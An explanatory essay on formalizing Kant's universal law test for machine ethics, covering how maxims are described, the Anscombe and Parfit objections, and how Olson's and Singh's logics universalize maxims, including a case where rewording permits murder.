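# Maxim description and the universal law test in Kantian machine ethics

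## Kant's universal law test as a procedure for machines

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a German philosopher who held that morality rests on a single principle that binds every rational being. He called it the categorical imperative, where "categorical" means that the command applies regardless of what a person wants. "Save money if you want a comfortable old age" no longer applies to someone who stops caring about comfort, but Kant thought that "do not make lying promises" always applies. He worded the principle in several ways, and later philosophers drew from the first wording a test that people can apply to a plan before they act on it. The test looks enough like a procedure that researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build computer systems that can reason about right and wrong, have tried to write it in a form a computer can run.

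### The two formulas

The Formula of Universal Law is Kant's first wording of the categorical imperative. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he states it as a command to act only on a maxim that one "can at the same time will" to become a universal law. A maxim is, roughly, the principle on which a person acts. An agent who follows the formula considers whether the principle behind a plan could hold as a law for everyone. The formula does not mention specific acts such as lying, killing or stealing.

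The second wording, the Formula of Humanity, commands us never to treat humanity, in oneself or others, merely as a means, but always also as an end. "Humanity" here means the capacities that let people reason, set goals and pursue them. The word "merely" matters because people often use one another without doing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, gives the example of a passenger who uses a taxi driver to get across town. This is permissible because the passenger pays an agreed fare and the driver can consent to the arrangement. A lender cannot consent in this way when the borrower lies about repaying. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the wrong of the false promise to deception that pushes someone into a situation they never agreed to.

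Kant considered these to be formulations of the same law, with the later ones bringing it closer to intuition. He did not explain in what sense they are the same, and scholars still argue about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most straightforward reading is that each formula, properly applied, generates exactly the same duties.

### What a maxim contains

Kant distinguishes a maxim, the subjective principle on which a particular person acts, from a law, the objective principle on which any rational being ought to act. A maxim may reflect the person's ignorance or inclinations. Applying the Formula of Universal Law means checking whether a maxim could become a law.

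A maxim is usually written in three parts. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) implements the universal law test in software that checks logical proofs. Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "In circumstances C, do act A for goal G," and takes the three parts from the Kant scholar Onora O'Neill. The circumstances are the conditions under which the policy applies, such as being short of cash. The act is a kind of behaviour, such as falsely promising to repay a loan, rather than a single event. The goal is what the agent wants to bring about, here having the money. Singh defines willing a maxim as adopting it as a principle to live by, so that the agent does the act whenever the circumstances hold.

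A simple list of forbidden acts leaves out the agent's goal. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, compares a murderer who cuts a victim with a knife and a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life. A machine that follows the rule "do not harm" would reject both acts until a human added an exception for surgery. The maxims of the two acts already differ because each maxim includes the agent's goal. Olson's own logic includes only the act and the goal. He leaves out the circumstances because an agent could otherwise adjust them until the maxim passed the test.

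### The four steps

Kant did not number any steps. O'Neill and the political philosopher John Rawls, among others, read the formula as the summary of a decision procedure, which can be set out like this:

1. State the maxim of the proposed action.
2. Universalize it: imagine a world in which everyone acts on that maxim.
3. Look for a contradiction between acting on the maxim and willing that world.
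4. Return a verdict. If there is a contradiction, the agent may not act on the maxim; if there is none, the agent may.

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts four steps, but it divides the search for a contradiction in two and treats the verdict as what follows.)

Kant's best-known example is the false promise. A man needs money and knows that he will not be able to repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a certain date. Kant gives his maxim as follows: when I think I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to pay it back, though I know I never shall. The maxim includes the circumstances and the act, but the man's goal of getting out of distress has to come from the surrounding story.

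Universalizing turns the man's private policy into a general one, under which everyone who believes himself to be in need promises whatever he likes, with no intention of keeping his word. Kant asks his reader to picture this as a law of nature in an imagined world, the universalized world, where people act this way as regularly as dropped stones fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the inhabitants can be assumed to know about the law.

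The next step is to imagine the man in this world, still holding his maxim. He intends to get money by giving his word, but nobody there takes the word of a person in his position. Kant claims that the law "would make impossible the promise and the end one might have in making it." Later interpreters disagree about which of these two impossibilities the argument needs. On either reading, the man cannot consistently will both his own plan and a world in which everyone shares it, so under the test he must not act on the maxim.

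The contradiction arises only when the agent combines the maxim with its universal version. The maxim alone contains none, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because a person can consistently follow a policy of lying when it pays. The argument does not rely on a forecast that one more lie will bring down the credit system, or on whether the man would enjoy living in the universalized world. Olson stresses this last point, because a test of what the agent would want is closer to the Golden Rule. Kant also sets prudence aside. He allows that the lie might fit with the man's future welfare, and says that the question of whether it is right remains.

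Kant considers this kind of inconsistency a moral fault, not just muddled thinking, because people who break a duty make an exception for themselves. They still will that the opposite of what they do should remain the law. The borrower exempts himself from keeping promises, yet his lie works only because most people who promise to repay mean it.

The procedure also gives obligations indirectly. If a maxim of omitting an act fails the test, the agent must perform that act. Olson accordingly defines an act as obligatory for a given purpose when omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

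### Two kinds of contradiction, two kinds of duty

Other maxims could become universal laws without contradiction, but an agent still cannot rationally will that they do. In another of Kant's examples, a man who is doing well sees other people struggling and decides that their troubles are not his concern. He will not take anything from them or envy them, but he will not help them either. Kant concedes that a world run on this law could exist, and even thinks humanity would do better in it than in a world where people talk about benevolence and cheat whenever they can. But the man cannot rationally will such a world, because he might someday need other people's help and sympathy, and his own law would leave him no hope of getting them.

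The false promise produces a contradiction in conception because nobody can coherently think of its maxim as a universal law. The refusal to help can be conceived as a universal law, but it produces a contradiction in the will because willing that law conflicts with something else the agent already wills as a rational being.

This second argument needs an end that the agent cannot simply renounce, and Kant says little on this point. If the man is too proud to accept help even to avoid ruin, he might escape the argument. Olson uses a stronger premise to prevent this. His agent refuses ever to help others so that she has time for leisure. Olson assumes that no rational agent stays alive without help from somebody at some time (everyone has been an infant, and most people eventually need a doctor), and that willing anything requires being alive. An agent who wills a world without help therefore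 wills a world in which she is not alive, while her willing presupposes that she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different argument for the parallel case of a man who neglects his talents. By natural necessity everyone wills their own happiness, happiness depends on developed talents, and a rational agent who wills an end also wills the necessary and available means to it.

Both repairs seem to supplement the consistency test with a fact about what human beings need. Adding this fact is reasonable, but a machine would have to get it from somewhere other than the test.

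A contradiction in conception marks what Kant calls a strict duty, and a contradiction in the will marks a wide one; much of the literature calls these "perfect" and "imperfect" duties. A strict duty allows no exceptions to suit the agent's inclinations, so the borrower may never act on his maxim. A wide duty requires people to do something sometimes and to some extent, a formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Thomas Hill. The comfortable man must give up his policy of never helping, but he keeps a good deal of freedom over whom he helps, when, and how much.

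The difference matters in practice to a programmer. A strict duty rules out an act every time it comes up. But Olson derives only a duty to help some agent or other from the failure of the no-help maxim. No single refusal breaks that duty, so a machine that had proved the theorem would still have no instruction on whether to help a particular person.

### Why the test attracted machine ethics

Many systems in machine ethics start from a list of human-written moral rules, such as do not harm, do not lie, and help others. Olson objects that such lists leave out an agent's purposes and depend on people being able to state their moral intuitions in advance, with every exception and conflict settled. The Formula of Universal Law might avoid this difficulty. It names no particular act, so a programmer could encode it without first deciding which acts are wrong. The machine would derive the prohibitions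 from the formula and ordinary non-moral knowledge of the world.

The philosopher Thomas Powers made an early case for the idea in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006). He argued that a rule-based ethical theory suits machines because it generates rules for action and "rules are computationally tractable", meaning that a computer can feasibly work with them. He wrote that, among such theories, Kant's first formula offers a procedure that can be formalized, and he sketched three designs for the reasoning involved. His claim about tractability is plausible for rules that a machine already has, but it does not show that producing rules by running maxims through the test is equally manageable. Powers presented his paper partly as a survey of the remaining challenges.

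Singh also compares Kant's theory with its main rivals. A machine that judged acts by their consequences would need to know the state of the world before and after each act, and the computation would grow with the number of people affected. A machine that judged character would need a way to represent it, which nobody knows how to supply. A maxim, by contrast, has the same short form whether the act affects one person or a million. This advantage holds less well for the third step, because deriving the verdict on the false promise requires knowing that lenders do not lend to people they disbelieve. Singh accepts that her system needs such facts but says they are few and uncontroversial.

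She also values being able to inspect a proof. Her software can list the facts behind a verdict, which a system trained on examples of human moral judgments often cannot do.

Most of this work uses deontic logic, which adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to "and", "or", "not" and "if". In the version Singh uses, O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. This logic specifies how obligations relate to one another but does not contain Kant's Formula of Universal Law, so she adds it as an axiom.

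Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, built a formal model of the Formula of Humanity rather than of the first formula. They too thought the first formula should be possible to formalize, since Kant claims that applying it is in some cases a purely formal matter.

All of these arguments concern what happens after a maxim has been stated. Kant states each character's maxim in the *Groundwork*, and the software likewise has to be given one. Singh's system accepts only sentences already written in her logic, and she describes translating real situations into maxims as an open problem. Olson assumes that some earlier process has formulated the maxim, and calls this "a sincere limitation." The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had long before objected to Kant that the test is useless without a rule for which description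 of an action goes into the maxim. Actions do not come with stated maxims, so someone must write one before steps two to four can start.

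## How one action yields maxims with opposite verdicts

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, argues that Kant's universal law test is "useless without stipulations" about which descriptions of an action are relevant when someone writes a maxim for it. She complains that Kant felt too strongly about lying to notice that a lie might have some other relevant description, such as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances."

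A Kantian can concede the first complaint, which is about Kant's own convictions, but the second is about the formula, whoever applies it. Anscombe also makes this second complaint against the utilitarian John Stuart Mill. Mill held that when an action falls under one established principle of utility, people should follow that principle. Anscombe replies that we can describe nearly any action so that it falls under several such principles.

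### Acting under a description

The idea behind the objection comes from Anscombe's work on action, above all her book *Intention* (1957). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she wrote the book after publicly opposing Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. She opposed the degree because Truman had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One defence of Truman was that he had killed nobody and had merely signed a piece of paper. He did sign a piece of paper, but by signing it he had people in two cities killed.

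Anscombe holds that a single action has many true descriptions and is intentional under only some of them. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man whose job is to pump water, which he does by raising and lowering his arm. He is also beating out a regular rhythm and casting an odd shadow on a rock. He is pumping water on purpose, but probably not casting the shadow on purpose. One way to find out is to ask him why he is doing each of these things. The action is intentional under a description if he mentions something he hopes to achieve, but not if he answers "I didn't know I was doing that."

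This helps Kant somewhat, because a maxim is the principle the agent acts on and so leaves out the shadow. But several descriptions usually remain, because intentional actions are linked as means and ends. The man moves his arm to operate the pump, and he operates the pump to send water to the house. *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* (O'Neill, 2004) recalls Anscombe's own version of the case, in which the water is poisoned. The man moves his arm and thereby pumps water into a cistern, poisons the supply, poisons the people living in a villa, and kills a group of war criminals. If he knows all this and wants it to happen, he does each of these things intentionally. A maxim of pumping water looks harmless, a maxim of poisoning a household does not, and people would argue about a maxim of killing war criminals.

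In *Intention*, Anscombe suggested that we can usually say which description of a person's action would come to mind at once if we were reporting it to someone who could not see the person. O'Neill doubts that this will settle much, because several descriptions might come to mind, or the wrong one might. She notes that people in disputes over abortion and civil war describe the same act in competing ways. The choice between these descriptions can have "momentous ethical implications," and she knows of no simple or general way to make it.

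### Four maxims for one false promise

Suppose that John Doe is short of money on 3 March 2026. He tells a lender "I will pay you back by June," does not mean it, and gets the loan. Suppose also that John is an egoist, who always does whatever benefits him. Each of the following maxims fits what he did.

| Maxim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get the money. | Fails (contradiction in conception) | If everyone in need did this, lenders would stop believing the promise and it would no longer get anyone a loan. |
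| When I need money, my name is John Doe and it is 3 March 2026, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get the money. | Passes | Very few people could ever act on this maxim. Lenders would go on trusting borrowers, so the promise would still work. |
| When I need money, I will utter the words "I will pay you back by June," in order to get the money. | Passes | Nothing in the maxim makes the words false. Honest borrowers act on it too, so lenders could go on believing them. |
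| I will do whatever benefits me. | Fails (contradiction in the will) | John can imagine a world of egoists, but he cannot rationally will it, because he will sometimes need help from people who gain nothing by giving it. |

All of these maxims are consistent with the facts. The verdict on the plain false-promise maxim reverses when John adds two true details, and it reverses again when he removes one of them.

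The two maxims that fail do so in different ways. The false-promise maxim violates a strict duty, while the egoist's maxim is most naturally read as violating a wide one. The egoist's maxim also fails for a reason that isn't specific to promises, so it would fail even when John kept his word because doing so served his interests.

### Wrong acts that pass

The maxim with the name and date is a tailored maxim, meaning one whose details were chosen so that it passes the test. Singh gives a similar example in a footnote: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." She accepts that this maxim passes but ought to be prohibited. She points out that rejecting it because a liar's name is morally irrelevant would require a definition of moral relevance. Her system has none, which she lists among its limitations.

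The philosopher Derek Parfit used a stranger case to make the same point, which he called the rarity objection. The blog post *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes the case from his book *On What Matters*. A thief takes a wallet from a woman who is wearing white, eating strawberries and reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*, and his maxim is to act in precisely this way whenever he can. He can will this maxim as a universal law because hardly anyone else will ever be in a position to follow it.

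These cases exploit the way the test works. The universalized world reveals a wrong by multiplying it. A million false promises destroy the trust that one false promise relies on. If a maxim applies to almost nobody, there is nothing to multiply, and the universalized world looks just like ours. The wallet thief's maxim also mentions neither the thief's own name nor a date, so a programmer who banned only those two details would still have to let it through. (Several people have proposed more careful filters.)

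Leaving out a detail, like adding one, can make a maxim seem harmless. In *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, Hoesch and Sticker (2021) imagine someone pointing a gun at another person and acting on the maxim "I move my finger if I am in the mood to do so!" The maxim does not mention the gun, and moving a finger is usually harmless. They reply that the maxim is too general to pass the universal law test. If everyone acted on it, each of us would live in permanent danger of being shot by someone who felt like moving a finger, and nobody can rationally will such a world.

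This reply works for a human reader, who knows that fingers sometimes rest on triggers. But it reintroduces the gun, which the maxim left out, as a fact about the universalized world. A computer given only the maxim would not find the danger unless someone also supplied that fact.

One could make the same reply about the maxim of saying "I will pay you back by June." Perhaps if everyone in need said these words, whether or not they meant them, lenders would stop believing them. The maxim would then fail for the honest borrower as well as for John. The verdict depends on how many liars we put into the imagined world, which the maxim does not specify.

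### Innocent acts that fail

In a stock example, someone acts on a maxim like "On Sunday mornings, when others are at church, I will play tennis in order to have a free court." Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in asking whether an act would still achieve its goal if everyone acted on the maxim. This maxim fails because the courts would be full, yet playing tennis at a quiet hour wrongs nobody. If the player's maxim is instead "When a court is free, I will play tennis for exercise," it passes the test.

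The tennis player and the false promiser both have plans that work only because most other people do something else. The false promiser abuses the lender's trust, while the tennis player uses a court that nobody wanted. That seems to be the morally important difference, but it cannot be detected just from the fact that a plan stops working when everyone adopts it.

Singh's other example is a man who marries another man in order to share a life with him. Critics of Kant argue that if all men acted on the maxim "When I am a man, I will marry a man," sexual reproduction would stop. A Kantian might ask where the contradiction lies, since an end to reproduction would not obviously keep the man from spending his life with his husband. Singh reports that Kantians usually respond by keeping the goal and rewording the rest of the maxim as "When I love a man, I will marry him," which passes the test.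 She adds that finding this version requires knowing that people generally marry for love and not solely because of a partner's gender.

The rewording is surely right. The man replaced one true circumstance with another, and the maxim went from failing to passing. John Doe did much the same when he added his name to his maxim. We accept the first change and not the second because we think love is a good reason to marry and being called John Doe is no reason to lie. A critic with different beliefs about marriage could insist on the original wording, and the universal law test would not show which of the two maxims to test.

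### Parfit's mixed maxims

The problems so far come from maxims that describe an act too specifically or too generally for the test to judge them well. Parfit's mixed maxims objection would stand even if the test judged every maxim correctly. A mixed maxim is a policy that a person can follow in both permissible and wrong acts. An egoist whose policy is to do whatever serves his own interests will sometimes cheat and steal, but he will also sometimes repay his debts, and he will put on warmer clothes when he is cold.

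Policies this broad are common in Kant. Hoesch and Sticker cite two of his examples, "increase my wealth by every safe means" and "let no insult pass unavenged," each of which covers many kinds of acts and situations. Parfit restates Kant's formula as a ban on acting on any maxim that we could not will as a universal law. He leaves out the contradiction in conception because he doubts that it identifies bad acts. We could not will egoism as a universal law, so it seems to follow that the egoist acts wrongly when he repays a debt. Parfit thinks this is plainly false.

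One answer, which Hoesch and Sticker credit to Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm, is that Kant's formula directly evaluates only maxims, not acts, so repaying the debt can still be right even though the egoist's maxim is bad. Parfit had already considered a similar suggestion, that what the egoist does is fine while "his doing of it" is wrong, and he rejected it with two cases. In one, an egoist takes medicine or puts on warmer clothing. In the other, a man hoping for a reward jumps into a fast river to save a child, at a risk so great that nobody could demand it of him. Parfit saw no sense in which either man acts wrongly.

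Hoesch and Sticker think the maxims of the egoist and the rescuer show that both men are ready to do terrible things. The egoist would have taken the medicine to cure his cold even if someone had told him that another patient would die without it. The rescuer would have thrown the child into the river himself if that had created the chance of a reward. Hoesch and Sticker also borrow an example from the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, in which a reformed gangster feels remorse for the person he was as well as for what he did. They would let the rescuer keep seeking rewards if he added the condition that he does not violate anyone's rights.

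Someone might not trust an egoist of this kind around their medicine, yet still doubt that he does anything wrong by putting on a coat. The examples show that a person's policies matter morally, but they show less about whether a particular act is wrong. Hoesch and Sticker recognise that this leaves a harder version of the objection. If one maxim can lead to both good and bad acts, we may learn nothing from a verdict on the maxim about which acts are permissible. A system could not decide whether to make a particular payment just by learning that egoism is a bad policy.

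They discuss three ways to respond:

- **Give up on judging acts.** O'Neill sometimes suggests that Kant cared mainly about the quality of a person's will, and that judgments about acts are secondary. Hoesch and Sticker reply that Kant often does judge acts. They add that when someone is in danger and we could easily help, what matters first is that somebody helps, whatever their maxim.
- **Make maxims narrower.** Parfit himself would replace policies with descriptions of a specific act that include all of its morally relevant features and nothing else. The egoist's repayment would then get its own maxim and pass. But the reward-seeker and a saint who both save the child would now have the same maxim, so the test could no longer tell them apart.
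- **Look for any maxim that works.** Pogge and Nyholm propose that an act is permissible if the agent could have done it on at least one permissible maxim. An honest person could repay the same debt on a good maxim, so the egoist's repayment is permissible even though his own maxim is not.

Hoesch and Sticker prefer the last of these, but as it stands it makes tailoring worse. If one passing maxim is enough to permit an act, John only has to find one, and he can do that by writing his name and the date into a maxim, whether or not he acts on it. Parfit used the wallet thief to make this point. For almost any wrong act, someone can write a maxim specific enough to pass, so the proposal would permit nearly every act.

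Nyholm argues in defence that maxims are by definition very general, so the wallet thief's rule does not count as one. Hoesch and Sticker object that very general maxims have their own problems. For example, if "Keep your promises to friends!" means "no matter what," it requires people to keep a promise to lend a friend money for luxuries even when they owe that money to someone in need. Nobody could rationally will that everyone act this way, since anyone might become the unpaid creditor. If the maxim means "as long as nothing else is at stake," it does not apply when a promise conflicts with a debt, which is when a person needs guidance.

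Their own solution requires a permissible maxim to contain *only* morally relevant features, though not necessarily all of them. This rules out the strawberries and John's name. It also rules out a maxim of helping people in urgent need provided that the moon orbits the earth, because someone who made their help depend on the moon would not be very committed to helping. It still allows a maxim such as "Keep your promises, even at a small cost to a third person, as long as nothing further is at stake", which is general enough to be a policy and specific enough to guide action in many cases.

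Hoesch and Sticker argue that the relevant features are those that affect our reasons to want something to happen. If someone stands to gain a benefit, these include how badly off they are, whether others need it more, and whether they helped create it, but not their sex or skin colour. They concede that a purely formal principle might not supply this account, and they conclude that we need some basis for judging things better or worse before we apply any of Kant's formulas. Most people would probably accept that conclusion, but accepting it means giving up much of what drew programmers to the universal law formula, which seemed to need only non-moral facts.

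John could also get around the solution with the maxim of uttering "I will pay you back by June", which contains no irrelevant detail but omits a relevant one. To keep this maxim from permitting the false promise, Hoesch and Sticker would need to show that it is too general to will, as they argued about the moving finger. They admit that lying is hard for their view, because a maxim of making friends happy without violating anyone's right to physical integrity appears to permit comforting lies. They suspect that universal lying among friends would destroy the trust that makes friendship valuable, but they do not claim to have settled the matter.

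Kahn (2020), in *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, argues that the replies available a year earlier fail, and that attempts to use the Formula of Universal Law to identify *obligatory* maxims fail too. His alternative draws on Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* and uses the formula to assess action tokens, action types and maxims. An action token is a single event, such as John's repayment of one loan on one afternoon, while an action type is a kind of act, such as repaying loans. Separating the three at least makes clear what a mixed maxim combines. Someone can ask whether this repayment is permissible, whether repaying loans is obligatory, and whether egoism is an acceptable policy, without assuming that the answers must match.

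In *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, Kahn (2024) later applied the distinction between tokens and types to maxims. He argues, against Rawls, that Kant's test should apply to a maxim as a particular person holds it rather than to the maxim in the abstract. He appeals to the wording of the categorical imperative, to autonomy, and to the principle that "ought implies can." If Kahn is right, John cannot excuse himself by writing down a better maxim, because the test applies to the one he actually holds. We would then have to find out which maxim that is, and Hoesch and Sticker note that Kant himself thought we can never know for certain what maxim lies behind an action.

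### How the objection differs from tailoring and emptiness

Anscombe's objection applies to sincere agents as well as to dishonest ones who tailor their maxims. Nobody is cheating in the tennis example, and a man who describes his marriage in terms of gender may be entirely sincere. A sincere agent can also fail to notice what matters. O'Neill asks how we should judge people who do not see morally significant descriptions of their own acts, and how we can know that we are not missing some ourselves. People often treat the objection as a complaint about cheating and propose making agents state their real maxims, but even a rule that eliminated every tailored maxim would not answer O'Neill's questions. Tailoring is one symptom of the relevant-description problem, and it gets more attention because its examples are so odd.

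Anscombe's objection also differs from G. W. F. Hegel's charge that the Formula of Universal Law is an empty formalism. Hegel argued that consistency alone does not produce any particular duty. He pointed out that a world without property involves no contradiction, so theft contradicts something only if we have already assumed that property ought to exist. His objection is to the search for a contradiction and applies even if everyone agrees on the maxim, whereas Anscombe's arises earlier, when someone has to write the maxim down.

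The universal law test gives a fairly clear verdict on each of John's four maxims, but the verdicts conflict. This problem differs from Hegel's charge that the test is empty, since an empty test would not rule out false promises or egoism. A defender of Kant can answer part of that charge by pointing to facts about the world that the test can use, such as how lenders react to broken promises. But those facts would not help anyone choose among the four maxims.

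Still, the two objections can lead to the same result. If every act has some description that passes, and one passing description is enough, the test will forbid no acts, even if it forbids many maxims. Anscombe wrote that Mill needs a rule about relevant descriptions "if his theory is to have content." O'Neill's *Acting on Principle* (2013) argues that if the strictest versions of the categorical imperative yield nothing useful, they are formal enough that we should at least be able to establish this precisely. That is one good reason to write them in logic, even for someone who rejects Kant's ethics.

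Even without tailoring and emptiness, a dilemma remains. To apply the test, a person needs some sense of which features of a situation matter morally. If that sense is weak, they will not pick out the right maxim. But if it is strong enough for them to see that the false promise is the important thing about what John did, they may already know that he acted wrongly, and the test adds little. O'Neill raises this worry against Herman, who thinks that people rely on "rules of moral salience" to notice what is at stake before they test a maxim. Not every Kantian accepts the dilemma. Hoesch and Sticker cite Irina Schumski, who denies that applying Kant's formulas requires a prior notion of moral relevance.

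O'Neill also thinks that Anscombe was wrong to treat the problem as fatal to Kant and Mill but not to Aristotle. Any theory that judges acts under descriptions has to choose among them, and only radical views that judge each case without descriptions would be exempt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner raised the same problem against Anscombe's own defense of the Catholic position that couples may avoid pregnancy by timing intercourse but may not use contraception. She held that these are different kinds of act. They accused her of choosing the descriptions that gave her the answer she wanted, and argued that couples who use the rhythm method also take steps to make intercourse infertile.

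If every moral theory has this problem, it is little reason to prefer another theory to Kant's, but it still makes his test hard to automate. According to Herman, people typically learn in childhood which features of a situation call for moral attention, and they use this knowledge without having to state it. Singh's software has no comparable knowledge, so it cannot check whether the maxim it receives is the right one.

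## Turning a maxim into a universal law

The universal law test replaces the "I" in a maxim with "everyone." A maxim usually mentions more than the agent, though, and its other terms can be generalized too. In Olson's example, Karli wants to travel but has no money, so she plans to borrow some from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it. If we replace only Karli, everyone who wants travel money lies to Jan. Jan would stop lending, but other lenders might carry on as before. If we replace Jan too, everyone who wants travel money lies to somebody, or perhaps to everybody. We could also replace "travel," so that the law covers people who want money for any reason.

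A human reader usually picks a sensible version without noticing the choice, but a programmer has to write a rule that picks one every time.

### Kroy's partial formalization

The philosopher Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization of Kant's first two formulas in 1976. According to Olson, Kroy used the possible-world semantics of the logician Jaakko Hintikka, which analyses obligation in terms of what people do in morally ideal alternatives to the actual world. Olson finds Kroy's way of universalizing similar to his own but objects that Kroy ended up with "a more trivial Golden Rule," which forbids people from doing to others what they do not want done to themselves.

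The Golden Rule and the universal law test differ in what Karli has to imagine. Under the Golden Rule, she trades places with Jan and considers whether she would want a friend to lie to her about a loan. If she is rich by then and careless with money, she might not mind. She also imagines only one false promise, which leaves the practice of lending unchanged. Under the universal law test, she keeps her own place and imagines everyone else making false promises too.

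Singh wrote Kroy's version of the Formula of Universal Law into her proof software to compare it with her own, and her results fit Olson's complaint. In Kroy's version, an obligation on one person applies to everyone else too, but it does not prohibit acts that would be impossible if everyone did them, because holding everyone to the same rule is weaker than imagining that everyone acts on it at once.

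### Olson's logic and its universalizing rule

Olson's system is called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It sorts everything it can talk about into agents, actions and other objects. A constant is a name for one particular thing, such as *karli* or *jan*, and a variable stands for anything of its sort. Functions build new terms out of old ones, so *falsePromise(jan)* is the action of making a false promise to Jan. The logic has the usual "and," "or," "not," "if," "all" and "some," along with these expressions:

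| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(a, b) | Agent a does action b. With "not" in front, a omits b. |
| Wills(a, φ) | Agent a wills that φ be true. |
| Causes(Does(a, b), φ) | If a does b, this causes φ to be true. The act can also be an omission. |
| For(φ₁, φ₂) | "I will do φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂." This is a maxim. |
| Perm, Imp, Obl | Permissible, impermissible, obligatory. These attach only to maxims. |

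Because of the last row, this logic can't express "lying is wrong," only "lying for a particular purpose is wrong." Olson also adds rules about rational agents. An agent who acts on a maxim believes the act is a cause of the purpose. An agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it and does not will its opposite.

Karli's maxim looks like this:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

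To universalize it, Olson cannot require that everyone do exactly what Karli does, with the same friend at the same time and place. He needs the relevant *type* of act, and he acknowledges that O'Neill and Herman have both pointed out how hard it is to automate this. His solution goes by where each name appears in the maxim:

1. Collect the agent and every constant that appears in the purpose.
2. Collect the constants that appear only in the behaviour.
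3. Give each of these constants its own variable of the same sort, and substitute the variables throughout the maxim.
4. Put "for all" in front of the variables from step 1 and "there is some" in front of the variables from step 2. The law is that anyone who wills the purpose does the behaviour.

We can also write this in symbols. Let a be the agent, let the maxim be M = For(φ₁, φ₂), and let C(φ) be the set of constants in φ. Then T₂ = {a} ∪ C(φ₂) holds the agent and the constants of the purpose, and T₁ = C(φ₁) \ T₂ holds whatever constants are left in the behaviour. If σ is the substitution of variables for constants, the universal law of M is

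UL(M) = ∀(T₂σ) [ Wills(aσ, φ₂σ) → ∃(T₁σ) φ₁σ ]

In Karli's case the purpose is that she has travel money, so T₂ contains only *karli*. The behaviour mentions *karli* and *jan*, but *karli* is already in T₂, which leaves *jan* in T₁. If *karli* becomes a₁ and *jan* becomes a₂, the result is

∀a₁ [ Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)) ]

In English, the law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. This seems to be the right law, and Olson then proves that Karli's maxim contradicts it.

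The rule changes only names. "Having travel money" stays unchanged because Olson wrote it as a property of a person. If he had written *HasMoneyFor(karli, travel)*, with *travel* as a constant, the rule would have moved *travel* into the "for all" group, and the law would have covered everyone who wants money for anything. Both versions describe Karli's purpose accurately. The difference matters little for false promises, but a programmer could keep a detail fixed by writing it as a property instead of a name.

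The opposite mistake would occur if the programmer wrote Karli's whole act as one constant of the action sort. The rule would then replace that constant with a variable, and the law would be that everyone who wants travel money does something or other. Olson's logic avoids this because he assumes that actions always have an inner structure, like *falsePromise(jan)*.

Singh, by contrast, universalizes a maxim by supposing that everyone wills it, and in her code only the act has a slot for a person. The circumstances and the goal are complete sentences, such as "I am strapped for cash," which are true or false in a given world. Read literally, this means that everyone in her universalized world makes a false promise whenever the original agent is short of cash. If the act were "falsely promise Jan," everyone would lie to Jan. This doesn't undermine Singh's proof about lying, which assumes that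 nobody believes a statement once everyone utters it falsely. But it shows that two careful formalizations of the same sentence of Kant's can universalize a maxim differently.

### How moving Jan changes the verdict

Olson's rule treats a person in one way if the purpose mentions them and in another way if only the behaviour does. His second example shows how much can depend on this. Karli and Jan are now competing for a job, and Karli's maxim is to murder Jan in order to be hired over her and securely possess the job:

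For(Does(karli, murder(jan)), HiredOver(karli, j, jan) ∧ SecurelyPoss(karli, j))

Here j is the job. The purpose contains all three constants, so the rule puts "for all" in front of every variable:

∀a₁, a₂, j₁ [ Wills(a₁, HiredOver(a₁, j₁, a₂) ∧ SecurelyPoss(a₁, j₁)) → Does(a₁, murder(a₂)) ]

Under the universal law, anyone who wants a secure job over a rival murders that rival. Olson adds two background facts: murdering another candidate gets the killer hired and secure in the job only if nobody murders the killer, and someone else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the law, that person murders Karli, so she cannot secure the job by murdering Jan. She has willed that the murder both is and is not a means to her purpose, so the system rejects the maxim.

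Suppose that Karli instead describes her purpose as securely holding this job. This is arguably the more natural description, since being hired over Jan matters to her only because it gets her the job. Her maxim becomes

For(Does(karli, murder(jan)), SecurelyPoss(karli, j))

Jan now appears only in the behaviour, so the rule puts "there is some" in front of her variable:

∀a₁, j₁ [ Wills(a₁, SecurelyPoss(a₁, j₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, murder(a₂)) ]

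Under this law, everyone who wants a secure job murders *someone*. Karli's rival wants the job and so still kills someone, but not necessarily Karli.

Olson's background facts no longer produce a contradiction under the new purpose. His fact about when murder works concerns murders that get a person hired over someone else, so strictly speaking it no longer applies. We can shorten it to match the new purpose, so that murder secures a job only for people whom nobody murders. A contradiction then requires that somebody murder Karli, and neither the law nor the background facts imply this. In one possible world, Karli murders Jan and the rival murders a stranger, while nobody else wants a job and nobody murders Karli. This world satisfies the law and all the stated facts, so Olson's test permits the murder.

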